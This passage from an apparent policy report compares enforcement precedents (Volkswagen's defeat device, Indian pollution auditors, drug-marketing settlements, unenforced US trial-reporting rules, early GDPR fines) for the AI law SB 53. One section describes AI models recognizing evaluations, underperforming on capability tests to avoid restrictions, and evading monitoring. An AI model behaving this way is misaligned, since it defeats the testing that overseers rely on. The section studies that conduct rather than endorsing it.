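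Another explanation is that Volkswagen, as a carmaker, saw the 1998 case as a matter for truck makers, though it almost certainly knew the rule. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) lists cases against General Motors, Ford and Honda in the 1990s. It also lists a 1974 case against Volkswagen, which had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. In 1998 the EPA also sent manufacturers a letter requiring them to disclose and justify every feature that alters the emission controls.

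The difference between cars and trucks affected which vehicles the EPA tested and how. After 1998 it moved staff and equipment into truck testing, and road measurements became its main check on trucks in use. Volkswagen's software would have failed the truck test, according to CCJ's *EPA could have caught Volkswagen early on*. For cars, the EPA still checked manufacturers' results only with the standard laboratory cycles. It rarely picked diesel cars for testing because they were less than 1% of the American car market.

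We have little direct evidence of how likely Volkswagen's managers thought they were to be caught. Their conduct suggests they were confident they wouldn't be, particularly if the company did refine the software in the same year that the road results came out. They also had grounds for confidence, since cars from seven model years had gone on sale before anyone confirmed the device. Outside experts told the Inspector General's office that they had expected American penalties and reputational damage to be enough of a deterrent. But even a severe penalty deters little when the software can recognize the only test the regulator runs, because the chance of punishment is close to zero.

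Weak testing is therefore the best-supported explanation. Small penalties probably contributed, but small fines worked at the paper mills, whose own monthly reports exposed most violations.

### Testing and prosecution since 2015

Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA warned manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions likely in normal driving. Its "special testing" uses altered test cycles, new cycles and road measurements. In January 2017 the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of using a defeat device in Jeeps and Ram pickups. The Inspector General's office concluded in 2018 that the new controls were effective. The European Union, where diesel cars were far more common, added a road test for new models in September 2017, but at first let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx.

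Detection clearly improved. It is less clear that other manufacturers became more honest, because Fiat Chrysler's vehicles dated from before the scandal and Hino continued to falsify data after it.

Hino pleaded guilty in March 2025. Its sentence included a $521.76 million fine and a five-year ban on importing its diesel engines into the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Hino Motors Ltd* (2025).

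The federal government has since retreated from prosecuting people who sell or install defeat devices for vehicles already on the road. In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop these criminal cases, as CBS News reported in *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations. The department now argues that tampering with a vehicle's diagnostic software is only a civil offense, which the EPA's career lawyers dispute. In July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such crimes (Reichley 2026, *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*). A 2020 EPA study found that owners had removed the emission controls from about 550,000 diesel pickups in a decade, nearly as many as Volkswagen's American total, and that these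 trucks had emitted 570,000 extra tons of NOx.

The National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) emphasizes that civil penalties remain, and a manufacturer that lies to the EPA could presumably still face charges like Volkswagen's. But the expected cost of cheating may be falling. A federal judge in Michigan has ended a class action against Fiat Chrysler and Cummins over their marketing of Ram diesels, holding that the Clean Air Act overrides the claims, according to Law360's *FCA, Cummins Win Ram Diesel Suit Over EPA Preemption*. Buying back customers' cars was Volkswagen's largest expense, so similar rulings could matter more to a manufacturer than a smaller fine.

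### Changing who pays the auditor

Official tests can also mislead because the person running them has a reason to please the company. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. According to a research summary of an experiment that tried to fix this conflict of interest, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%.

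Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and followed them for two years. One group kept the usual audit system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, while a second team rechecked some of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

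Plants in both groups faced the same legal limits and penalties, so the improvement came from making the reports more truthful. The result is unusually good evidence of substantive compliance because the researchers measured the pollution themselves. But they introduced the changes together, so the main comparison can't show whether the random assignment, the central payment or the rechecking mattered most.

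Honest auditors would not have caught Volkswagen by repeating the standard test. Its cars would have passed every time.

### AI models that recognize tests

AI researchers have drawn the comparison with Volkswagen for several years. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behavior in AI systems, uses it to explain how a model might cheat on its safety tests. The survey also describes a simulated evolution experiment in which a researcher tried to eliminate digital organisms that reproduced too quickly in a test environment. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly there and quickly everywhere else, although nobody had programmed them to.

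Current models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. A reassuring result may therefore show only how a model behaves during testing, as Volkswagen's laboratory emissions results did for its cars.

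The deception can have different origins, though. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that people initiated most known cases of rigged evaluations. Some smartphones, for example, contain software that boosts their performance during common benchmarks. The paper identified no case in which a deception that began with the AI had led to significant harm. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) uses the term "evaluation faking" only for changes in behavior that a model makes without direct human intervention, and treats a developer's deliberate tampering separately. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that training can favor concealment without any intention to deceive, much as predators favor camouflage in their prey.

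Prosecutors could charge Volkswagen over what its employees knew and hid. But a developer whose model has learned to recognize tests may publish a misleading score in good faith, and SB 53's exception for good-faith statements might protect the developer. Punishing only developers that know about the problem could discourage developers from looking for it.

American car regulation avoids part of this difficulty. A defeat device can be illegal even if it results from a poor design decision or a misunderstanding of how the engine works, and manufacturers must disclose every feature that alters the emission controls, whatever its purpose. A similar rule for AI would require developers to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a likely test, and to report what they find.

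Checking a language model would be harder than checking a car. A regulator can drive a car on an ordinary road, where the software has no test to recognize, but a language model can find clues that it is being tested in the wording of a task. Training the behavior away is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that penalizing models for evading oversight can teach them to evade the monitoring instead.

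## Drug companies' settlements over off-label promotion

Large American drug companies had less reason than Volkswagen's managers to think nobody would catch them, because their own employees kept reporting them to the government. Over about a decade, the companies paid billions of dollars for promoting drugs for uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved, and some paid more than once.

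The FDA approves a drug for specific uses, after trials have shown it to be safe and effective for them. Doctors may also prescribe it "off-label", for other uses they judge appropriate. This is common and sometimes good medicine. *United States v. Caronia*, a decision of the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, cites an estimate that off-label uses made up 21% of prescriptions for 160 common drugs. Manufacturers, however, could not market a drug for off-label uses. Without some such rule, a company could run trials for one narrow use and then market the drug for many others. The government inferred the rule, which no statute stated explicitly, from the ban on selling "misbranded" drugs, including any whose label lacks adequate directions for use. It reasoned that no label has adequate directions for a use the FDA never approved.

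### Three settlements

Warner-Lambert had approval to sell Neurontin as an add-on treatment for epileptic seizures. According to the US Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million to Resolve Criminal & Civil Health Care* (2004), the company also promoted it for migraine, attention deficit disorder and bipolar disorder, even though a study had found that a placebo worked at least as well for bipolar patients. It took doctors to Hawaii and the Atlanta Olympics, calling them consultants although they did little consulting. It paid others to let a sales representative sit in on appointments and suggest treatments. Neurontin's sales rose from $97.5 million in 1995 to nearly $2.7 billion in 2003. The $430 million settlement equaled about nine weeks of the drug's American sales, according to The Pink Sheet's *Neurontin Settlement Of $430 Mil. Is High For Off-Label Case* (2004).

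Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, after the conduct in the criminal case, and reached a much larger settlement of its own in 2009. That settlement mainly concerned Bextra, a painkiller Pfizer had promoted for uses and doses the FDA had refused to approve for safety reasons, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*. Bextra had reportedly earned $1.7 billion in profits by the time Pfizer withdrew it in 2005, more than half of it from uses the FDA had rejected. The $2.3 billion Pfizer paid was less than three weeks of its total sales, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*.

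GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion in 2012 and pleaded guilty to misbranding the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin and to leaving safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia out of its reports to the FDA. The US Department of Justice alleged in *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* that the company promoted Paxil for children using a journal article that presented a failed trial as a success. The three drugs brought in about $28 billion over the years concerned, according to figures in The New York Times at the time. Much of that came from lawful sales, and part of the $3 billion was for other drugs and for misreported prices, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

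| Settlement | Drugs in the criminal case | Period of the conduct | Criminal fines and forfeitures | Civil payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner-Lambert, 2004 | Neurontin | before June 2000 | $240 million | $190 million |
| Pfizer, 2009 | Bextra | until 2005 at the latest | $1.3 billion | $1 billion |
| GSK, 2012 | Paxil, Wellbutrin, Avandia | 1998–2003 for the antidepressants, 2001–2007 for Avandia | $1 billion | $2 billion |

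None of the three settlements included charges against an executive, although under the first, prosecutors could still charge Warner-Lambert's former managers, according to California Healthline's *Pfizer Agrees To Settle Neurontin Whistleblower Lawsuit for $430 Million*.

### Repeat offenders

Earlier settlements did little to deter Pfizer from illegal marketing. The company negotiated the Neurontin settlement itself, so it knew what such a case cost. Yet Mike Loucks, then the acting US attorney in Boston, said in 2009 that during those negotiations Pfizer "was itself in its other operations violating those very same laws". The 2009 settlement was the fourth since 2002 over illegal marketing by Pfizer or its subsidiaries, and the earlier ones had totaled only $513 million, according to *Feds Hit Pfizer with a $2.3 Billion Fine* (2009).

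Like Pfizer, most large drug companies have paid government penalties. In JAMA, Arnold, Stewart and Beck (2020) collected federal and state penalties for all kinds of illegal activity against 26 large drug companies from 2003 to 2016. Twenty-two of the companies paid a total of $33 billion. At all but one of those 22, the illegal conduct lasted four years or more. Only four companies (Schering-Plough, GSK, Allergan and Wyeth) paid more than 1% of their revenue for the period. GSK alone had 27 penalties, worth nearly $10 billion according to Buntz (2020). The study left out class actions and foreign penalties, so the true costs were higher.

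Whether breaking the law was profitable depends on how the penalty compares with what the company gained from it, not with the company's total revenue. If the rejected uses of Bextra earned Pfizer $850 million, half of the drug's reported profit, then the criminal penalties alone, at $1.3 billion, exceeded the gain. But Pfizer could not have known that in advance, because nobody had ever paid a criminal fine that large in the United States. A manager who expected a penalty similar to the $430 million Neurontin settlement would have expected a profit even if certain of being caught. Even a manager who foresaw the $1.3 billion would have expected a profit as long as the chance of paying it was below about 65%.

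Four of the 26 companies had no penalties. Arnold and colleagues note that these firms may have had effective compliance programs or may have escaped detection. If their programs were effective, companies facing the same law and the same fines behaved very differently because of how people ran them. Arnold told The Medical Republic that the industry "is not a monolith" (*Most big pharma firms broke law in last decade*).

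### A penalty too large to use

The government could also impose a much heavier penalty than a fine by excluding a company from Medicare, Medicaid and the other federal health programs, which would then pay for none of its products. *The Exclusion Illusion* explains that exclusion is mandatory after conviction for certain offenses, and that the health department's inspector general decides whether to impose it in other cases. Lewis Morris, the inspector general's chief counsel, told the magazine Pharmaceutical Executive that exclusion would probably be "a back-breaker for any company".

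Exclusion would also have cut patients off from their medicines. Inspector General Levinson (2011) told the Senate that some manufacturers might believe his office would never exclude them for that reason, and might treat fines as a cost of doing business. They had evidence for this belief. *Twenty-seven Years of Pharmaceutical Industry*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen on penalties from 1991 to 2017, reports no known case in which the government had excluded a parent company.

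Pfizer's 2009 plea shows how far prosecutors went to avoid excluding a major drug company from federal health programs. The company that pleaded guilty was Pharmacia & Upjohn Co. Inc., a shell several layers down in Pfizer's chain of subsidiaries. It was created on the day Pfizer and federal officials agreed that it would plead guilty, according to Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary*. The government could exclude the shell without interrupting anyone's prescriptions. In Becker's terms, the punishment (F) was enormous, but its probability (p) was close to zero. The threat still made a trial too dangerous for large companies, so they settled.

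Morris described narrower penalties that the government might actually use. It could make a company sell the offending subsidiary or give up its exclusive right to a drug, and patients would keep their treatment either way. Authorities may need similar options for AI developers once hospitals and government agencies depend on their models.

Companies usually avoided exclusion by signing a corporate integrity agreement, a multi-year contract with the inspector general. Pfizer had signed three before 2009. Under such an agreement, a company typically hires a compliance officer, sets up committees, trains its staff and audits itself. Measures like these can be symbolic compliance. In the *Caronia* case, the drug maker Orphan Medical forbade its sales representatives to answer doctors' questions about off-label uses and had them fill in a form instead. But it paid the representatives according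 to their sales, and it hired doctors as speakers who were allowed to answer those questions.

GSK's agreement changed what employees stood to gain by breaking the rules, which another training course would not have done. The company had to stop paying sales staff based on sales targets for their territories, and had to be able to take back bonuses from executives if they or their subordinates committed serious misconduct.

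### Charging the executives

When a company pays the fine, the executives who ran the campaign may keep their bonuses. But in 2007 three top executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misdemeanor misbranding. They included the company's chief lawyer and its chief medical officer. Prosecutors only had to show that the executives had the authority to stop the illegal marketing, not that they had taken part in it, and Morris believed the prosecutor accepted that they had not. In 2008 the inspector general excluded all three from federal health programs. When Morris gave his interview, the exclusion stood at 12 years and they were appealing.

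This threat is easier to believe, because excluding an executive deprives no patient of a drug. It could also reach managers who would never notice a fine on the company. Morris hoped that executives elsewhere would start to think "I could be out of a job".

There is little evidence on whether charging managers personally deterred misconduct at other companies. Such charges stayed rare, so managers elsewhere had reason to think the risk was small. The result at Purdue was poor. In 2020 Purdue Pharma, an affiliate of the company in the earlier case, pleaded guilty to federal felonies over its opioid business. Many people also consider liability without personal fault unfair, and it might make good managers reluctant to take responsibility for safety.

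### When a fine becomes a price

At an industry conference, a major drug maker's chief compliance officer called settlements a "cost of doing business", according to Contract Pharma. The fine in the day-care experiment seemed to produce roughly the same attitude in parents. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten centers in Haifa for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of the centers charged 10 shekels (under $3) to parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those six averaged 8 per center per week before the fine, 16 while it was in force, and nearly 19 after the centers dropped it. At the four centers that never had a fine, the average gradually fell from 10 to about 8.

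Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and cannot rule out either. The fine may have relieved parents of their guilt about keeping a teacher late. Or parents may have feared some unstated punishment, such as losing the child's place, until they concluded from the fine that nothing worse would happen.

The guilt explanation fits a corporation poorly, because its lawyers were probably estimating costs before any fine arrived. The other explanation fits better, since a company under a new law also has to guess how harsh the authority will be. A mild first penalty could lower the company's estimate of F even as it raises its estimate of p. Under SB 53, a company has less to learn from a first penalty because the $1 million maximum is already public.

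The Haifa experiment may not generalize even to other parents. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in online surveys, and fines reduced the lateness that respondents predicted for themselves. Those answers were hypothetical, but a French city that actually fined late parents also got the opposite result from Haifa. Its fine rose with the delay and the family's income, the city explained how lateness burdened the staff, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. A fine backed by a believable larger penalty may work differently from one that appears to be the maximum penalty.

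From 1994 to 2003, the Swedish drug industry's own watchdogs fined companies a total of €108,000 for unethical antidepressant advertisements, or 0.009% of antidepressant sales, according to *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*. Raising the standard fine from €1,100 to as much as €15,800 did not reduce the number of rulings against companies, although paper mills had responded to fines of similar size. This is probably because a mill gained little from neglecting a pump, whereas misleading advertisements are meant to raise sales. The fines were too low to deter the companies, which explains the result without assuming that they felt they had bought a license to mislead.

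### A sales representative's appeal

For years, companies pleaded guilty to misbranding without challenging in court the government's power to punish off-label promotion. Alfred Caronia, a sales representative at Orphan Medical, did challenge it after a doctor working with investigators recorded him in 2005 recommending Xyrem, a powerful sedative approved for narcolepsy patients, for chronic pain and other unapproved uses. His employer and a doctor it paid to promote the drug both pleaded guilty, but Caronia went to trial, and a jury convicted him of a misdemeanor.

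In December 2012, five months after GSK's plea, a divided Second Circuit threw out the conviction on free speech grounds. It held that "the government cannot prosecute pharmaceutical manufacturers and their representatives" under the drug law for speech promoting the lawful off-label use of an approved drug (Brownlee, Taylor and Gould, 2012, *Second Circuit Vacates Misbranding Conviction for Pharmaceutical Representative on First Amendment Grounds*). The decision narrowed the rule that companies had paid billions for breaking, at least in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the states the court covers.

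The decision protected promotion that the Federal Bar Association (2013) describes as truthful, so it gives little protection to a company that misreports a trial. It also left open whether prosecutors could still use promotional speech as evidence of a drug's intended use, according to WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Invalidates Misbranding Conspiracy Conviction on First Amendment Grounds* (2012).

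An attorney general choosing a first case under SB 53 faces a related risk, because much of the law concerns what developers publish. A suit over a plainly false statement would be safer than one that depends on a court reading the law's wording broadly.

### Did promotion change?

Morris told Armstrong that most drug companies "get it" and that the days of free dinners and golf trips were over. He added that some repeat settlements came from misconduct at companies the offender later bought, such as Warner-Lambert. Pfizer also said it had introduced new procedures for marketing and sales after 2009, according to The Tan Sheet's *Pfizer Says With "No Way Of Winning," Avoid Government Investigations*. Neither source is neutral, since Morris's office ran the integrity agreements and Pfizer was describing itself.

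The dates strengthen the reply. GSK's promotion of Paxil and Wellbutrin ended in 2003, before the Neurontin settlement, and Bextra left the market 11 months after it. The record payments of 2009 and 2012 were therefore mostly for conduct from before companies could have learned much from the first case. Lyrica, also covered by Pfizer's 2009 civil settlement, is an exception. It went on sale in 2005, so if the allegations are true, Pfizer promoted it illegally after signing the 2004 agreement.

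A count of settlements also rises when enforcement improves. The Neurontin whistleblower received about $24.6 million and the six whistleblowers in the Pfizer case shared more than $102 million, which must have encouraged others to come forward. A fall in the count can be just as misleading. Federal criminal penalties against drug companies dropped from $2.7 billion in 2012–2013 to $44 million in 2014–2015, according to Public Citizen figures in Fortune (2016). Crime is very unlikely to have fallen by 98% in two years. Prosecutors may have become more cautious after *Caronia*, or may have run out of old cases. Separating these explanations would take a measure of promotion that doesn't depend on whom the government pursues, such as regular surveys of what sales representatives tell doctors.

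## The clinical trial reporting law that went unenforced

Missing trial results are easier to count than illegal sales pitches because a public registry lists the trials and their end dates. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on that registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The FDA has never fined anyone for failing to do so. The law is the closest precedent for SB 53 because both mainly require disclosure. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (2026) points out that the law does not tell sponsors how to design or run a trial.

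### What sponsors must post

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and medical devices if the trial has some connection to the United States. It excludes Phase 1 drug trials (small early studies, mostly of safety), feasibility studies of devices, and all observational research. Fewer than 15% of the nearly half a million trials on the registry appear to fall under the law, according to *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight*, which Califf wrote as FDA commissioner.

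The sponsor, usually a company or a university, must submit results within a year of the "primary completion date", when researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. The results are a set of tables showing who took part, what happened to them and what side effects they had. Sponsors can get more time in some cases, such as while they seek approval for a new product. Regulations that took effect in January 2017 clarified many details, so the first results under them were due in January 2018. A federal court ruled in February 2020 that the requirement also applies to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

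The maximum fine is $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each day the violation continues more than 30 days after a public notice from the FDA. Greenberg Traurig gives the current daily figure as $15,107. The government can also withhold research grants, seek a court order or prosecute.

### How many reported

Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of Oxford University published the main study of compliance in The Lancet in 2020. They downloaded the whole registry every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified the trials covered by the law whose results were due. They counted a trial as reported if the sponsor had submitted results, even if the registry's staff were still checking them.

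By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had submitted 1,722 of these on time (40.9%) and 2,686 in all (63.8%). The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days past the deadline, which means many late sponsors were not very late. The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018.

Companies were more likely than universities to report on time. Their odds of doing so were about three times those of sponsors outside industry and the federal government, which were mostly universities and hospitals. If a university trial had a one-in-three chance of meeting the deadline, a similar company trial would have had a chance of about 61%. Experience mattered even more, since sponsors with many trials had almost twelve times the odds of those with few. Although no one had ever paid a fine under this law, the drug companies that paid billions over their marketing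 were therefore among the better performers.

If the FDA had sent a public notice about each of the 1,523 trials without results, and the sponsors had ignored it for a year after the 30 days ran out, the daily fines would have come to about $5.6 billion. The government collected nothing, but the $5.6 billion is hypothetical, because the daily fine starts only after a public notice and the FDA had not yet sent any in 2019.

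### Private letters, then public notices

Before a public notice, the FDA normally sends a warning letter called a Pre-Notice of Noncompliance. These letters were private for years, until researchers led by Reshma Ramachandran of Yale obtained them through a public-records request. The FDA had sent only 58 between 2013 and April 2021, most of them in two bursts, in 2013–2014 and from 2020 (Craven, 2021, *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*). Drug companies received 56% of the letters and federal agencies none, according to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Disclosure*, although some agencies run trials themselves.

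The letters seem to have worked on their recipients. Fifty-seven of the 58 concerned missing results, and the median time to submission was 22 days. Sponsors that could submit results in three weeks probably already had the data and had not got around to reporting it.

The FDA issued its first public notice in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma. The company had completed a trial in June 2017, so its results were due in June 2018. The FDA had written to it privately in July 2020, when the results were two years late. Four more public notices followed by the end of 2023. By then the FDA had sent over 100 warning letters, and Califf reported that more than 90% of them had led recipients to address the problem. None of the five public notices led to a fine.

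The 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of recipients posted results, because some may have shown that the law didn't cover their trial. The FDA (2024) also said, in a reply to campaigners who had asked for tougher enforcement, that it had closed some cases without getting any results, for instance because the company no longer existed.

The FDA was slow to close the cases that became public. Its own table, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, shows that it sent closing letters 108 to 304 days after the notice. The sponsors may have submitted their results well before that, but the FDA evidently did not treat the 30-day limit as a trigger for fines.

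### Why waiting was cheap

The FDA gives a sponsor two chances to avoid a fine. The sponsor has about 30 days to comply after the warning letter and another 30 after the public notice, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). A sponsor can therefore ignore the deadline, submit its results when a letter arrives, and pay nothing.

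A sponsor that waits for a warning letter before reporting its results pays to prepare them only if a letter comes. Even if all 58 letters had concerned the 1,523 trials in the Lancet study, fewer than 4% of those trials would have drawn one, so a sponsor that waited would have saved, on average, more than 96% of the cost of preparing its results. A larger fine would not reduce the incentive to wait, because a sponsor that reports after getting a letter never pays a fine. An attorney general who always let AI developers correct a late document privately would give them the same reason to wait.

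Real sponsors have other reasons to report. Many feel they owe it to the patients who volunteered, and universities may worry about their grants. But a manager with more urgent work had little to fear from putting off reporting.

### From 2023 to 2026

Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a group that campaigns for access to medicines, prompted the FDA's 2024 letter. It had asked the FDA to send at least 250 warning letters a year, fine sponsors that ignored a public notice, and publish a list of the warning letters. The FDA agreed only to the list. It posted all its past letters in December 2023 and said it would add new ones every quarter. UAEM welcomed this but noted that the list held just 131 letters, while thousands of trials were breaking the law.

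The FDA defended its caution with two practical arguments. No software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to read confidential files one trial at a time. To impose a fine, the agency must also prove the violation before an administrative judge, and the sponsor can then appeal twice. Both arguments are fair, but they better explain why the FDA would impose few fines than why it imposed none in almost two decades.

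In a much broader effort on March 30, 2026, the agency emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results, as the FDA (2026) announced two weeks later. An internal analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covered. The emails were automated, so staff did not have to review each case. TranspariMED, a campaign group that had suggested the approach, wrote in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) that this was probably the first time the FDA had contacted most of the recipients about the duty to report results.

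Formal action also continued at its usual pace. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026), the lawyers Wicks and Clissold counted 232 warning letters since 2013 and eight public notices since 2021. In October, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Duchesnay had already received a warning letter about a trial of its morning-sickness drug in pregnant adolescents.

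| Step | Number sent or imposed | Visible to other sponsors? |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder email | over 2,200 recipients, March 2026 | Only the total |
| Warning letter (Pre-Notice) | 232 by April 2026 | Since December 2023 |
| Public notice of noncompliance | 8 by July 2026, apparently 10 by November | Yes |
| Fine | 0 | – |

### Did sponsors without a letter change?

The FDA's success rate covers only sponsors that received a letter. There is little evidence about what happened at the companies and universities that didn't receive one, so it is hard to tell whether the letters deterred them too.

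The share of results that are missing seems to have fallen, from 36% in the Lancet study to 21.5% now in a widely used independent tracker that TranspariMED cites. But part of that fall would have happened even if no sponsor had become more punctual, because late results keep arriving. In September 2019, no deadline in the study had passed more than about 20 months earlier, whereas some deadlines are now more than eight years old. The share reported on time would be a better measure.

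Other research suggests that the law itself changed behavior in at least some groups. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug center, summarizes a 2025 study he co-authored. It found that reporting improved after the 2017 regulations, particularly for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH can withhold those sponsors' next grant, which may be a more believable threat than a fine nobody has ever paid. Tidmarsh also cites newer research in which large companies again outperformed academic medical centers, and he suggests that the companies' dedicated regulatory staff make the difference.

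*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, a small study of approved neuropsychiatric drugs, found the most striking improvement. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of 101 trials from before the law applied and for all 41 trials from afterwards. Journal publication also improved. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, ten were never published in a journal and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. All six of the later trials without a positive result were published, only one of them with a misleading interpretation. Six trials is a very small sample, but the law was meant to produce this kind of substantive change.

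But these sponsors were unusual because they were asking the FDA for approval. The law requires applicants to certify that they have complied, and few companies would want to give a false certification to the agency deciding on their drug. Even these sponsors may be slow to report results. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that results for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 took more than a year to appear on average, although some of that delay was probably lawful.

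### Optional duty or effective letters

The compliance figures only partly support critics' view that years of FDA inaction taught sponsors to treat the deadline as optional. If each overdue trial that drew no response made enforcement seem less likely to sponsors, reporting should have got worse over time. In the Lancet study it was flat, and it has probably improved a little since then. Inaction may still have kept the on-time rate near 41% when it could have risen, but nobody can observe that directly.

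The FDA believes its letters are "highly effective" and that fines have been unnecessary. A reminder is the right remedy if sponsors mostly miss the deadline through carelessness. Wicks and Clissold, whose firm advises such sponsors, blame staff turnover and unclear responsibility more than concealment. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time of the 2026 messages, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results "far too often". Carelessness and deliberate suppression surely both happen, and a reminder does little about suppression.

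The FDA is probably right that its letters work on the sponsors that receive them, and its critics are probably right about the system as a whole. Sponsors reply quickly to the letters, but so would sponsors that had decided to wait for one before reporting, so the quick replies don't show that fines are unnecessary. The agency itself estimates that nearly 30% of results are missing, so the letters clearly haven't persuaded everyone else. Similarly, fines against paper mills had a detectable effect on other mills, while orders and notices had none.

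The FDA could have gathered better evidence of whether its 2026 emails worked by sending them to a random half of the sponsors and comparing the two halves six months later. Instead, it wrote to everyone at once. TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients and check how many have posted their results. This will be useful, but it won't show how many would have done so without the email.

Economists have already run this kind of experiment on their own field. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) examined 317 studies with preregistered hypotheses and found public results for only 42% of the hypotheses eight to nine years later. Contacting researchers directly raised the share of available results by 6.2 percentage points, while raising awareness alone had no significant effect. If trial sponsors behave similarly, personal letters will help somewhat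 and general announcements hardly at all. The economists faced no threat of a fine, though, so the experiment did not test what a fine would add.

The FDA would have to impose a penalty to measure its deterrent effect. If sponsors that had received no letter then began to report on time, while reporting of trials not covered by the law stayed the same, deterrence would be the likely reason. A similar comparison around December 2023, when the warning letters became public, could show how much publicity adds.

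### What outside trackers added

The Oxford group behind the Lancet study also built a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, now run by the university's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science. It lists overdue trials by name, shows how many days late each one is, and ranks the sponsors. The stated reason for the site is that the FDA does not publicly track compliance. Without it, the agency's count of answered letters would have been almost the only figure available, and nobody could have compared it with the number of violations.

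Outsiders can also try to pressure sponsors by naming them. TranspariMED intends to check who responded to the 2026 emails, then publish the names of the companies and universities whose results are still missing. But a tracker's estimates are rougher than a regulator's. The Oxford tool has no access to the FDA's confidential files, and as of 2021 it left out the older trials that the court had added.

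The same site may also weaken deterrence. It lists the amount the government has claimed in fines, $0, beside the amount it could have imposed, so a sponsor's lawyer can quickly see that a fine is unlikely.

Outsiders could build a similar tracker for parts of SB 53, since anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, and watchdog groups already compare developers' promises with their conduct. They could not track incident reports, which are confidential. Outsiders can spot missing results on ClinicalTrials.gov because sponsors must register a trial before anyone knows how it will turn out, but no such earlier record exists to reveal an AI incident that a developer never reports.

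## Europe's first large data protection fines

The FDA never fined anyone over missing trial results, whereas European data protection authorities have issued thousands of fines since 2018, some of them very large. Most were issued under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organizations that handle personal data to have a legal ground, such as the person's consent, and to explain clearly what they do with the data. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Every EU country has its own authority, but the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads the case and consults the others, so the company doesn't face 27 investigations of the same practice. Ireland leads many of the biggest cases because Google and several other American technology companies run their European business from Dublin.

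### €50 million for Google

Two campaign groups, None of Your Business (noyb) and La Quadrature du Net, complained to the French authority, the CNIL, within days of the GDPR taking effect in May 2018. The CNIL then examined what people saw when they set up an Android phone and created a Google account. Its statement, reproduced in the EDPB's *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), describes two violations. Google scattered basic facts about its use of personal data across several documents, so finding some of them took five or six steps. It also failed to get valid consent for personalized ads, because it ticked the box in advance and made users agree to everything at once.

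The CNIL fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the complaints. The legal maximum was nearly €4 billion. France could act because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about Android accounts. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) called the fine the first significant GDPR sanction against a major internet company.

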